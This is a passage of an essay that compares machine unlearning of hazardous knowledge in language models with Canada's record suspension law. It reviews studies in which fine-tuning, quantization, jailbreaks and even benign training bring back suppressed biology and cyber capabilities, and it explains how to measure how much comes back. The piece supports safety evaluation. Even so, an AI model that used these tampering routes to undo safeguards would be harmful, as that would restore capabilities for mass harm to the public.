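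This overlap doesn't prove that an edit's location makes it easy to undo, but the diagnosis is more convincing because the researchers' own method, which avoids the shared directions, holds up much better against fine-tuning. The wider claim that unlearning is shallow also calls for some caution. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, point out that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so knowledge that seems to return in those tests may partly be new.

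### What a WMDP score can show

Most of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test that Li and colleagues published with RMU. It has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions deliberately leave out instructions for weapons and instead cover precursor or closely related knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

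They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge. The second point seems right, but the first is more reliable for a model that never learned the subject than for one a developer has trained to do badly on it.

An early version of the paper tested CUT, a close relative of RMU, on Zephyr-7B. The biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while the score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model could no longer do much better than guessing on the biology and cybersecurity questions, but its weights may still have held the knowledge, and it may also have lost some harmless knowledge.

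A fall to 25% may mean that a model has lost harmless knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge. According to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions harmless. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still answer those 20 as well as before. If it started at 58%, its expected score would be (108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128, or about 30%. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B gives about 28%, so its score of 24.9% after CUT suggests that CUT also removed some harmless knowledge.

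*SHRED* (2026) also questions whether the forget set contains the knowledge that the cybersecurity questions test. For 46% of the questions, a keyword from the correct answer appeared in the forget set. The researchers read five of these matches and found that only one reflected shared knowledge. Another question asked what a short computer program would print, and its only link to the forget set was the word "checksum". The researchers estimate that a model could have learned the answers to roughly 10–15% of the questions from the forget set. Five matches are a very small sample, but if forgetting some documents about hacking stops a model from working through a program, the method has probably damaged the model's ability to read code. The problem looks smaller for biology, where the keyword overlap was 93%.

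A WMDP score is thus much like an ordinary record check, which comes back empty whether the applicant has no convictions or a suspended one. A model that scores 25% may never have learned the subject, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer show it in answers to multiple-choice questions. It may also be too damaged to answer, which has no equivalent in a record check.

The law specifies what an ordinary record check leaves out, and some organisations can ask for a vulnerable sector check, which looks further. Nobody has a similar list of what WMDP misses, so researchers have to search for remaining knowledge in other ways. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the activations of models treated with CUT. It did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the method had done more than hide the knowledge. But a simple classifier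 can miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form. Sondej and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the strongest known attack on unlearning, and it often restores what these methods suppressed.

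## What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning often restores the scores that unlearning lowered, but a higher score doesn't by itself show that the old knowledge was still in the weights. Suppose researchers suppress a model's knowledge of virology, then fine-tune it on virology papers, and it answers virology questions well again. The fine-tuning may have made the old knowledge accessible, which would mean the unlearning had only sealed it. But the same fine-tuning would also improve a model that had never learned any virology, so it may instead have taught the model the subject afresh, in which case the unlearning may have removed the old knowledge.

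Canadian officials can tell a restored criminal record from a new conviction, because when the Parole Board revokes a suspension, the record returns to the CPIC database with the same offence, date and sentence as before. Knowledge in a model carries no date, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether fine-tuning restored it or added it. They can fine-tune the model on some facts and test it on others, or they can give the same fine-tuning to a model that was never trained on the material and compare the two.

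### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. A model may know that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights that result from it would be the same whichever year was true, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols,

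$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the original weights, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is close to the idea of expungement, after which the law treats a person as never convicted.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They make the model unlearn all of them, fine-tune it on most of them, and test it on the rest. If a model fine-tuned on facts like the Pac-Man date then gives the right year for Juan Carlos, that year was probably in the weights all along.

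They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. Three of their four sets of questions covered things the model had learned in its original training. One set was about the dates of twentieth-century events, and another came from MMLU. The third contained the 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions that remained after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.

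On all three sets, unlearned models that had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the other material fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates. They concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the information.

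The fourth set, made up of invented people with random birth years, gave a different result. The researchers first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning. When they then used gradient ascent or wrong answers to make it unlearn the birthdays, it regained less than 35% of the original accuracy, although recovery after RMU remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and therefore easier to remove. However, fine-tuning had recovered the information in an earlier version of the set, which accidentally repeated some names with different birthdays. The test's results thus depend heavily on how carefully researchers build the set of facts.

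Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the ones they had held back, against 25% for guessing. The same check wasn't possible for the dates and the WMDP questions, because there is no copy of Llama 3 that was never trained on that material. For those sets, the claim that the facts are independent rests on how the researchers selected them. A model might pick up some general hints from the fine-tuning, such as which wrong answers question-writers tend to invent. But such hints seem unlikely to explain most of the recovery, since fine-tuning added only about six points in the birthday check.

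Deeb and Roger also made the test harder by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 83%. They acknowledge that a method could defeat the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model. The test also works only for separate facts. The skill of writing code can't be divided into independent pieces, and presumably neither can much of what makes a capability dangerous.

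### Comparing with a model that never saw the material

The other control needs a model that never learned the subject, which usually means training one from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did this with small models. They trained one on English and Korean text and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. Someone who could only question the bilingual model would have concluded that it had never learned Korean.

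When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned only by imitating the oracle, picked up Korean at about the oracle's pace, so the imitation training had not made the bilingual model faster. All three had behaved alike before fine-tuning, and the most likely explanation is that the bilingual model's weights still held some of its Korean. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, using multiplication and division as the abilities to unlearn.

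These models had only 100 million parameters, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, whereas hazardous biology is a far smaller part of a commercial model's. But larger experiments point the same way. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on that material, while earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and found that filtering was ten times more robust to such fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. Since unlearned models relearn a subject so much faster than models that never knew it, they are probably not learning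 it from nothing.

Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the material can also reveal, before any fine-tuning, what an ordinary test misses. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models from five families. For each, they trained a matched reference model on the same text without the facts to be unlearned. Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely it resembles such a reference on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that did well by this standard still retained the facts when tested with new wordings. On these, the loss was on average 2.82 nats (units of log probability) lower than for facts the model had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

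When Yang and Yeung repeated the same training, the results for individual facts could shift by nearly one nat. A small difference between an unlearned model and the reference model, which never saw the material, may therefore reflect only variation between training runs.

A rise in score after fine-tuning is not always recovery. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) compared how quickly models regained forgotten answers with how quickly they learned a control task. For Apertus-8B, the probability of the correct answer rose about 0.18 more on the forgotten material than on the control. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the difference was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, so its improvement gave no evidence that the forgotten answers were still in the model.

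### How much comes back

A simple way to express recovery is as a share of what unlearning took away:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after fine-tuning} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

The share is 0 if fine-tuning changes nothing and 1 if it returns the model to its original score.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, provide figures for a worked example. Qwen3-8B originally scored 64.8% on the biology part of WMDP. After gradient ascent applied across the whole model, it scored 38.9%. They then fine-tuned it on biology questions from the same benchmark, and within 25 steps it was back at 61.0%. The recovered share is

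$$\frac{61.0 - 38.9}{64.8 - 38.9} = \frac{22.1}{25.9} \approx 0.85$$

so about 85% of the lost score had returned.

Das and Roy's own method, LOCUS, is more selective. It locates the parts of the model that contribute most to hazardous answers by swapping in activations from similar but harmless questions and measuring what changes. It then edits only those parts, and is designed to avoid changes that would affect other abilities. On the same Qwen3-8B model, LOCUS lowered the score to 37.8%. Fine-tuning raised it to only 44.5% after 25 steps, but to 58.4% after 100. The table gives the percentage scores for all three models in the study and the recovered shares calculated from them.

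| Model | Unlearning method | Original | After unlearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | Share at 25 | Share at 100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent | 64.8 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | LOCUS | 64.8 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 58.4 | 25% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Gradient ascent | 60.9 | 38.6 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 86% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | LOCUS | 60.9 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 24% | 74% |
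| Phi-4-mini | Gradient ascent | 58.6 | 40.5 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 82% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | LOCUS | 58.6 | 39.8 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 22% | 74% |

LOCUS slowed recovery considerably, but every model had regained about three-quarters of its lost score after 100 steps. Das and Roy therefore say that their method delays recovery, not that it deletes the capability. A suppressed capability can return gradually, unlike a suspended conviction, which is either in the active files or out of them, so a seal on a capability is better described by how long it lasts.

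Deeb and Roger's 88% is based on a "recovery rate", which is calculated differently from the recovered share. They divide the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, without subtracting the accuracy left after unlearning. On Das and Roy's figures for gradient ascent, dividing 61.0 by the original 64.8 would give 94% instead of 85%. The same method would give 60% even before fine-tuning, when the model had recovered nothing. Correct guesses also raise the ratio, so Deeb and Roger's result of under 35% for the invented birthdays may represent very little recovery.

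Correcting for guessing does not change the recovered share. Atil and colleagues correct multiple-choice scores by subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn and dividing by the remaining 75%. When all three scores in the recovered share are corrected this way, the 25% drops out of each subtraction and the 75% cancels. However, none of Das and Roy's models fell to the level of guessing. Gradient ascent removed about 65% of what Qwen3-8B scored above that level, and the recovered share covers only the part that was removed.

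The share can also overstate recovery, because fine-tuning on test questions may teach a model how to answer such questions as well as reviving what it knew. Deeb and Roger allow for this by fine-tuning the original model too, but Das and Roy's baseline of 64.8% is for the original model without the extra training. If the same fine-tuning had raised that model's score to 70%, say, the recovered share after 25 steps would be 71%. The sample is also fairly small, as Das and Roy set aside a fifth of the biology questions, or about 255, for final testing. The sampling error on a score of 61% is about three points, which would move the share by about 12 points either way. Their error bars cover differences between training runs but not sampling error.

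The main weakness of Das and Roy's experiment is that they did not fine-tune a model that had never learned the biology, so they cannot separate recovery from new learning. The gradient ascent results look much more like recovery. All three models' scores rose quickly and were within 0.3 points of the originals after 100 steps, and there is no obvious reason why learning the subject from scratch would bring them so close. The slower rise after LOCUS is harder to interpret because some of it could be new learning. If so, LOCUS removed more than the recovered share suggests.

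### Other signs that the knowledge remains

Some methods bring back knowledge without training, so they avoid the problem of new learning. One is quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work in which quantization restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. Rounding the weights cannot teach a model new facts, so the restored knowledge must already have been there. Deeb and Roger similarly point out that jailbreaks can extract information from models treated with RMU.

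Researchers can also look for the knowledge in a model's activations, as Li and colleagues did with a simple classifier. Das and Roy used similar classifiers, known as linear probes, on Qwen3-8B's activations for biology questions. The probes were right more than 76% of the time in the later layers of the original model. After gradient ascent, the model answered only 38.9% of the questions correctly, but the probes were still right about 67% of the time, so most of the information was evidently still in the model.

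After LOCUS, the probes' accuracy in the edited layers fell to about 31.5%, not far above guessing. Das and Roy take this as evidence that LOCUS erased the concepts from those layers. But fine-tuning the model afterward brought back 76% of the lost score. Either the probes missed knowledge still in the weights, or the fine-tuning taught the model a good deal. A low probe score is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high score is that it remains. Deeb and Roger make the same criticism of probes on RMU models.

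Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning suggest why suppressed knowledge lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only some of its grammatical rules. The models soon stopped producing sentences that used the missing rules, but they remained able to interpret such sentences for orders of magnitude more training steps.

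The models eventually lost this ability as well. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to small random changes that build up in the weights long after the behaviour has changed. They saw a similar gap between behaviour and internal knowledge when they trained a model on two languages and fine-tuned it on one. Neither experiment used an unlearning method, and the artificial language is far simpler than a real one. Still, the results fit the evidence that unlearning changes behaviour early. They also suggest that a developer who stops training once a model no longer gives dangerous answers will probably stop well before the underlying knowledge is gone.

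Several different changes inside a model can produce a low score. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how sensitive the weights were to hazardous text before and after unlearning with 12 methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, three methods barely changed this sensitivity. RMU changed it by about 7% for hazardous text and 6% for related harmless text, so its effect was hardly specific to the hazardous material. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that even a large change would not prove that the knowledge was gone.

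### Where recovery is slow or partial

Unlearning has generally held up poorly against fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), researchers undid every unlearning method they tested on hazardous biology, and fine-tuning was especially effective. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can recover forgotten material even when the training examples share only its sentence structure.

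But some methods hold up better than others, and not always just because they start with a lower score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test to compare two versions of an unlearning method, one with an added component designed to resist fine-tuning. The comparison used versions of the models that scored almost the same on the unlearned questions. On both datasets tested, the models with the added component recovered less on the questions held back from fine-tuning. This design rules out both new learning of the tested facts and a head start for one method as explanations. Such a comparison is necessary because, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out, a low score before further training puts no limit on what the training restores.

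In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li and Li (2026) argue that unlearning is usually vulnerable to retraining because it often activates previously dormant parameters that block the unwanted answers, leaving a "fragile inhibitory shell" over intact knowledge. Their method keeps unlearning from using those parameters, and they report that it resists retraining better than earlier methods.

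The strongest contrary evidence comes from the same experiments that showed how badly imitation can fail. Lee and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy only the outputs of an unlearned model. The new model kept the useful abilities but was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones, in some cases almost as slow as a model that had never seen the material. The suppressed knowledge apparently remained in the old weights. This method replaces the file instead of sealing it, and it takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning.

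Lee and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model. They partially reset the unlearned weights, then repaired them by imitation. This slowed recovery on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but it also lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and retained ability. The researchers think the repair needed more training data.

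### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most of these results measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which can differ greatly from what a user would see. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a method reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with openly worded hazardous requests by 91.4%, but its accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The researchers conclude that the method mainly taught the model to refuse. Someone who had already narrowed a problem to a few possibilities could still ask the model to choose between them.

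The recovered share is useful only when unlearning has substantially lowered the score, so it would mean little for this model. In the version tested for recovery, unlearning had lowered the score by only 1.16 percentage points, or 23 of the 1,987 questions. If fine-tuning changed the number of correct answers by a dozen, the recovered share would change by about 50 percentage points.

Multiple-choice questions can also give away their answers, for example if the correct option is usually the longest. A model that uses such clues may appear to have kept or regained knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built smaller sets of biology questions to limit these shortcuts, including one in a cloze format, in which the model completes a statement instead of choosing a letter.

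Even if the questions are sound, a model that regains 85% of its WMDP score has not necessarily regained 85% of its ability to help. Helping someone through a long and difficult procedure also takes planning and the ability to correct mistakes, which WMDP hardly tests. An unlearned model may have kept those abilities, in which case recovering a few facts could restore more of the danger than the recovered share of the score suggests.

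## What ends the seal: a new offence and further training

In the recovery experiments, researchers restored suppressed knowledge to find out whether the weights still held it. Outside the laboratory, it matters more who can restore it and on what grounds. The *Criminal Records Act* specifies both for criminal convictions. A record suspension ends either by revocation, which the Parole Board decides, or by cessation, which is usually automatic.

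### Revocation

Under section 7 of the Act (Department of Justice Canada, June 2024 text), the Board may, but does not have to, revoke a suspension if the person has a new conviction for a summary offence, is no longer of good conduct, or knowingly lied or hid something important in the application. According to the Parole Board of Canada, the process usually starts when the RCMP reports a new conviction.

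The good-conduct ground does not require a conviction. *Pardoned Offenders in Canada* (Wallace-Capretta, 2000), a study for the federal government, gives the Board's definition of good conduct at the time as "a conviction-free period, with no suspicion or allegation of criminal behaviour". Wallace-Capretta found that the Board had refused applications between 1988 and 1992 for reasons such as continued association with criminals and charges that never led to a conviction. If the Board applies the same standard to revocations, a person could lose a suspension without a court finding them guilty. The Board cannot use this ground to revoke suspensions for simple possession of cannabis, although the other two grounds still apply.

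Section 7.1 gives the person the same right to written notice and a reply as an applicant whom the Board intends to refuse.

### Cessation

Under section 7.2, a suspension ends when a court convicts the person of an offence prosecuted by indictment. A conviction for most hybrid offences also ends it, even if the prosecutor proceeded summarily. This rule covers hybrid offences in the *Criminal Code* and in the main federal drug and firearms laws. The prosecutor's choice, which can double the wait for a suspension, therefore seldom affects whether a new conviction ends it.

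The Act makes an exception for the basic offences of impaired driving and refusing a police test for alcohol or drugs. If the prosecutor proceeds summarily, the suspension continues unless the Board revokes it. This exception may benefit many people, since liquor and traffic offences were the most common reason for a pardon to end in Wallace-Capretta's sample, at 35.8%.

Parliament introduced the automatic route in 1992, in amendments meant to streamline the system. This route needs no decision from the Board, but a court still has to convict the person first. The RCMP then handles nearly all the cessations.

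A suspension also ceases if new information convinces the Board that the person was not eligible when it made the order. This ground requires no misconduct. For example, the Board may have miscounted a waiting period.

### One example of each

The woman in the earlier example, whose shoplifting conviction the Board suspended on 15 October 2024, could lose her suspension by either route. Suppose that in March 2026 a judge convicts her of impaired driving that hurt nobody, and that the prosecutor proceeded summarily. Her suspension does not cease, but the RCMP informs the Board, which writes to her in May that it proposes to revoke it. She replies that she has completed a treatment programme and that her employer would dismiss her if the theft came to light. A Board member considers her reply and may leave the suspension in place. If the member revokes it, the 2018 theft goes back into the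 CPIC database, where an ordinary record check can find it.

Suppose instead that she steals a $40 sweater. Theft of goods worth this little is a hybrid offence, so her suspension ceases when the judge convicts her, even if the prosecutor prosecutes it summarily and the fine is small. The Board does not write to her beforehand, and she has no chance to argue that the suspension should continue. If the judge grants her a discharge, there is no conviction, and the suspension stays in force unless the Board decides that she is no longer of good conduct.

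### How often suspensions end

In fiscal year 2019-2020, 849 pardons and record suspensions ended, according to the Parole Board of Canada's *Record Suspension Decisions and Clemency Recommendations*. The Board revoked 409, and the other 440 ceased. By then, 28,118 (5.15%) of the 545,613 ever granted in Canada had ended.

The latest detailed figures are in the Parole Board of Canada's *Performance Monitoring Report 2022-2023* (2025), which reports 563 endings that year and a cumulative rate of 5.22%. It also revises the 2019-2020 total to 850. The Board's *Performance Monitoring Report Summary 2024-25* (2026) covers decisions on applications but not revocations or cessations. The Board's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) gives only a rounded figure of 95% for suspensions and pardons that had not been revoked or ceased to have effect, the same as in the previous two years.

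| Fiscal year | Revoked by the Board | Ceased | Total | Cumulative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010-2011 | 71 | 1,055 | 1,126 | 3.82% |
| 2011-2012 | 1,129 | 903 | 2,032 | 4.24% |
| 2018-2019 | 59 | 527 | 586 | 5.09% |
| 2019-2020 | 409 | 440 | 849 | 5.15% |
| 2022-2023 | 220 | 343 | 563 | 5.22% |

The cumulative rate doesn't measure the chance that a new suspension will eventually end, because it includes many recent suspensions that have had little time to fail. The yearly risk is very small. In 2022-2023, about one in a thousand of the roughly 542,000 suspensions and pardons still in effect ended, although that total presumably includes those of people who have since died.

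Revocations also vary far more from year to year than cessations do. The Board revoked 71 pardons in one year and 1,129 in the next. The conduct of nearly half a million people can hardly have changed that quickly, so the jump probably has more to do with how many files the Board processed. The low rate therefore partly reflects the Board's workload.

### Why the low rate does not carry over to models

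The main reason so few suspensions end is probably that people must go years without a new conviction before they can receive one. By comparison, the Parole Board of Canada reports that 25% of federal offenders, who are mostly people with sentences of two years or more, had returned on a new federal sentence 10 to 15 years after completing their last one. A new federal sentence takes a much more serious crime than the summary conviction that can end a suspension. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of the waiting period, because federal offenders have generally committed more serious crimes than people who apply for suspensions.

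The Board's judgement also screens out some applicants. Wallace-Capretta compared 1,128 people who received pardons with 330 whom the Board refused. Those refused had 4.1 earlier convictions on average, against 2.2 for those pardoned, and 61.2% had gone to prison for their most serious offence, against 27.9%. Both differences suggest that the refused applicants had a higher risk of reoffending. But she did not follow them afterwards, so her study cannot show that people with pardons reoffended less.

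Her second comparison supports the same conclusion. People whose pardons later ended had an average of 2.8 earlier convictions, compared with 1.8 for those who kept them. The pardons that ended had lasted 4.2 years on average, but the study followed pardons only until 1996, so it missed any that ended later.

Models don't go through this kind of selection. A person who has stayed out of trouble for ten years is probably less likely to steal, but ten years without giving dangerous answers won't make a model any slower to relearn virology when somebody fine-tunes it. The person also has good reason to protect her suspension because her own conduct can end it, while a model's seal depends on what other people do to the weights.

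Das and Roy's recovery figures come from fine-tuning meant to restore a capability. The rate in ordinary use would depend on how many people fine-tune a model and on what material, and a developer cannot track either once it has published the weights. The Canadian rate of about 5% is therefore no guide to how often a suppressed capability will return.

### A training run instead of a conviction

A suppressed capability returns after enough further training of a suitable kind. This looks more like cessation than revocation because no official has to decide anything. But even cessation normally follows a trial or a guilty plea, where the person could answer the charge. Whoever controls a model's weights can start a training run without any such proceeding and without telling the developer.

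People who train an unlearned model further may not know that they are ending a seal. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent. Training the unlearned models on unrelated data restored almost all of the performance they had before unlearning. This is hard to explain as new learning, since data on other subjects should not teach a model about biological weapons.

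Later work supports this finding but suggests that text "unrelated" in subject can still resemble the forgotten material in form. The 2026 study *Rethinking Benign Relearning* recovered forgotten material with examples that shared only its sentence structure. Doshi and Stickland also tested only two unlearning methods, and some newer ones resist fine-tuning better. The evidence therefore doesn't show that any further training will restore any suppressed capability, but a developer cannot assume that training on harmless text will leave the capability suppressed.

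A hospital might, for example, fine-tune an open-weight model on its appointment letters so that it can draft new ones. If this restored the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, the hospital would not have intended it and would have little reason to test for it. The same problem affects providers that keep the weights but let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A provider can search a customer's training data for hazardous material, but that would not catch the appointment letters, so the provider would also have to retest the model after each customer's training.

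The law has no close equivalent to harmless training that undoes a seal. A record suspension does not end because the person changes jobs or learns a language. The nearest match is cessation for ineligibility, which applies when the Board discovers that it should never have ordered the suspension. Similarly, if a few hours of harmless training can restore a capability, the suppression was probably inadequate from the start. The RCMP returns an ineligible person's record to the active files, but a developer that discovers a weak seal should strengthen it or withdraw the model.

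### The return as protection and as danger

This difference applies throughout the comparison. The RCMP returns a conviction to the active files because the person may have become a risk again, and employers and police regain information they may need to protect themselves or others. Fine-tuning that restores a model's knowledge of nerve agents, by contrast, brings back information that is itself dangerous.

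The reversal arises because a suspension mainly benefits the convicted person, whereas suppressing a capability protects the public. Ending a suspension harms that person but removes a small risk to the public. If a suppressed capability comes back, legitimate users regain something useful, but the public loses protection.

A developer should therefore not copy the Act's triggers. Parliament made cessation so broad that stealing a sweater can end a suspension. That may be harsh, but a mistaken cessation mainly hurts one person and leaves the public no less safe than before the suspension. With a dangerous capability, caution requires the opposite rule, so if a user of a hosted model tries to get help with a weapon, the provider should restrict that user or strengthen the seal.

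The reversal has exceptions. Returning an old record may protect the public only a little, because the new conviction is already visible. An employer who can see someone's 2026 theft conviction learns only a bit more from the record of a 2018 theft. Returning the old record may even do harm. In *P.H.*, the judge accepted evidence that a criminal record makes work harder to find, and Wallace-Capretta lists unemployment among the factors associated with reoffending. Returning a capability can also do good, for instance by helping scientists who develop vaccines.

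These points weaken the contrast in individual cases but do not remove it. Bringing back a conviction may do little good, but it does not give anyone a new means of causing mass harm, as restoring a capability might. The vaccine scientists' need for the capability does not make it safe to restore for everyone.

### Restoring a capability for good cause

A better objection is that a custodian could deliberately restore a capability in order to protect the public, much as a conviction record is restored. Suppose a provider has suppressed detailed virology in its hosted model, and a public health agency asks for the full model during an outbreak. The provider could fine-tune the model on virology or, more simply, go back to a copy of the weights from before the unlearning, if it had kept one.

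Sections 7 and 7.1 of the Act could partly guide how a provider restores a capability. The Act keeps a conviction sealed unless the Board has a specific ground to act, and a provider could likewise publish a short list of grounds for restoring a capability and refuse every other request. The agency requesting the capability would have to produce evidence that the model would tell its scientists something they could not easily learn elsewhere. A named person would decide, but the provider could require several people to approve anything involving biological weapons, just as the Board's chairperson can assign a larger panel.

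The right to reply is harder to apply to AI models. Section 7.1 gives it to the person who stands to lose the suspension. If a provider restores a dangerous capability, its misuse could harm many people, and the provider cannot notify all of them. Someone would have to argue on their behalf, perhaps a government safety institute or an employee whose job is to oppose such requests. The provider would need to hear those arguments before restoring the capability, because users who had copied dangerous instructions would still have them if it later reversed its decision. During an outbreak, waiting for a hearing could lead to deaths, and section 7.1 contains no emergency procedure.

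The grounds themselves do not transfer. Two of them concern a person's behaviour since the suspension, whereas a provider would have to judge how badly the agency needs the capability and how well the agency can protect it. A lie in an application for a record suspension can lead the Board to unseal the conviction, but if the agency had lied in its request, the provider should seal the capability again.

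The provider could run a separate copy of the full model for the agency alone and delete it after the outbreak, while all other users kept the suppressed version. This is more like the minister's power to approve the disclosure of a suspended conviction while the suspension stays in force than like revocation, which ends the seal for everybody by returning the conviction to the files that ordinary checks search.

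## Who may look behind the seal

Canadian law lets some people see a suspended conviction without ending the suspension, and the provider of a hosted model can do much the same with a suppressed capability. The comparison works best on this point because, in both cases, one custodian holds the sealed material and can give one person access without opening it to everyone else.

### Exceptions in the Criminal Records Act

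The main exception is ministerial approval. According to the June 2024 text from the Department of Justice Canada, section 6(3) lets the minister approve the disclosure of a suspended conviction if disclosure is desirable in the interests of the administration of justice or serves the safety or security of Canada or an allied or associated state. Both grounds are broad, although the cabinet can make regulations that list factors the minister must consider.

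Section 6.2 is much narrower and doesn't require the minister's approval. If a fingerprint found at a crime scene belongs to someone with a suspended record, the police may receive that person's name, date of birth and last known address. The same applies when they are trying to identify a dead person or someone with amnesia. The police may guess that the person has been before a court, but the section doesn't entitle them to learn about the conviction.

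A provider could also release only the part of an answer that the user needs. For example, a company that makes DNA to order might ask whether a customer's sequence resembles a dangerous virus. A model with full knowledge of virology could answer yes or no without explaining why. But someone could still submit many variants to see which ones passed, so the provider would have to check who was asking.

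### The vulnerable sector check

Section 6.3 sets out the most detailed exception. Suppose the Parole Board has suspended a man's conviction for voyeurism against an adult, and he now applies to coach a children's swimming team.

The RCMP has already flagged him in its database as having a suspended conviction for an offence on Schedule 2 of the Act. The schedule consists mainly of sexual offences, such as sexual assault and incest, but it also includes abducting a child under 16. Nobody may look for the flag except as part of a vulnerable sector check.

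The swimming club can request this check because it is responsible for the children's well-being and a coach has a position of trust over them. The man must first consent in writing. The local police then search for the flag and find it, but this doesn't give them the file. They ask the RCMP to send his record to the minister, who may release all of it, part of it or nothing. The police give the club whatever the minister releases only if the man has also consented in writing to that disclosure. The club may use the information only to assess his application.

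Requiring his consent protects him less than it seems to, because if he agrees to the search but refuses the disclosure, the club will probably guess why.

The flag also covers fewer offences than the file the police then request. If the woman with the suspended shoplifting conviction applied for the same job, the check would not reveal her conviction, because theft is not on Schedule 2. But once the police find a flag, the Act requires them to request "any record of a conviction" of that applicant, so the minister could also receive the man's other suspended convictions.

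The Act divides the work so that the police see the flag, the RCMP holds the file, and the minister decides what to release. A model's provider usually does all of this itself, but it could have one team check a customer's identity and another approve access, so that no single employee could unlock a dangerous capability.

The purpose of the check applies fairly well to AI models. The club gets the information because it has to protect children, and a provider might let a hospital's security team use a model's hacking skills because the team has to protect patients' data. But the team could also use what it learns to break into another hospital, so a provider has to examine the people who ask for access much more closely than clubs are examined under the Act.

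### A separate module for each subject

A provider could give users different levels of access by training a separate model for each level, with different subjects filtered out of the training data. This would be extremely expensive for a large model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The researchers did the work at the company AE Studio in collaboration with the AI developer Anthropic.

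Each layer of a language model contains a block of weights called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). GRAM keeps a large core MLP in every layer and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code.

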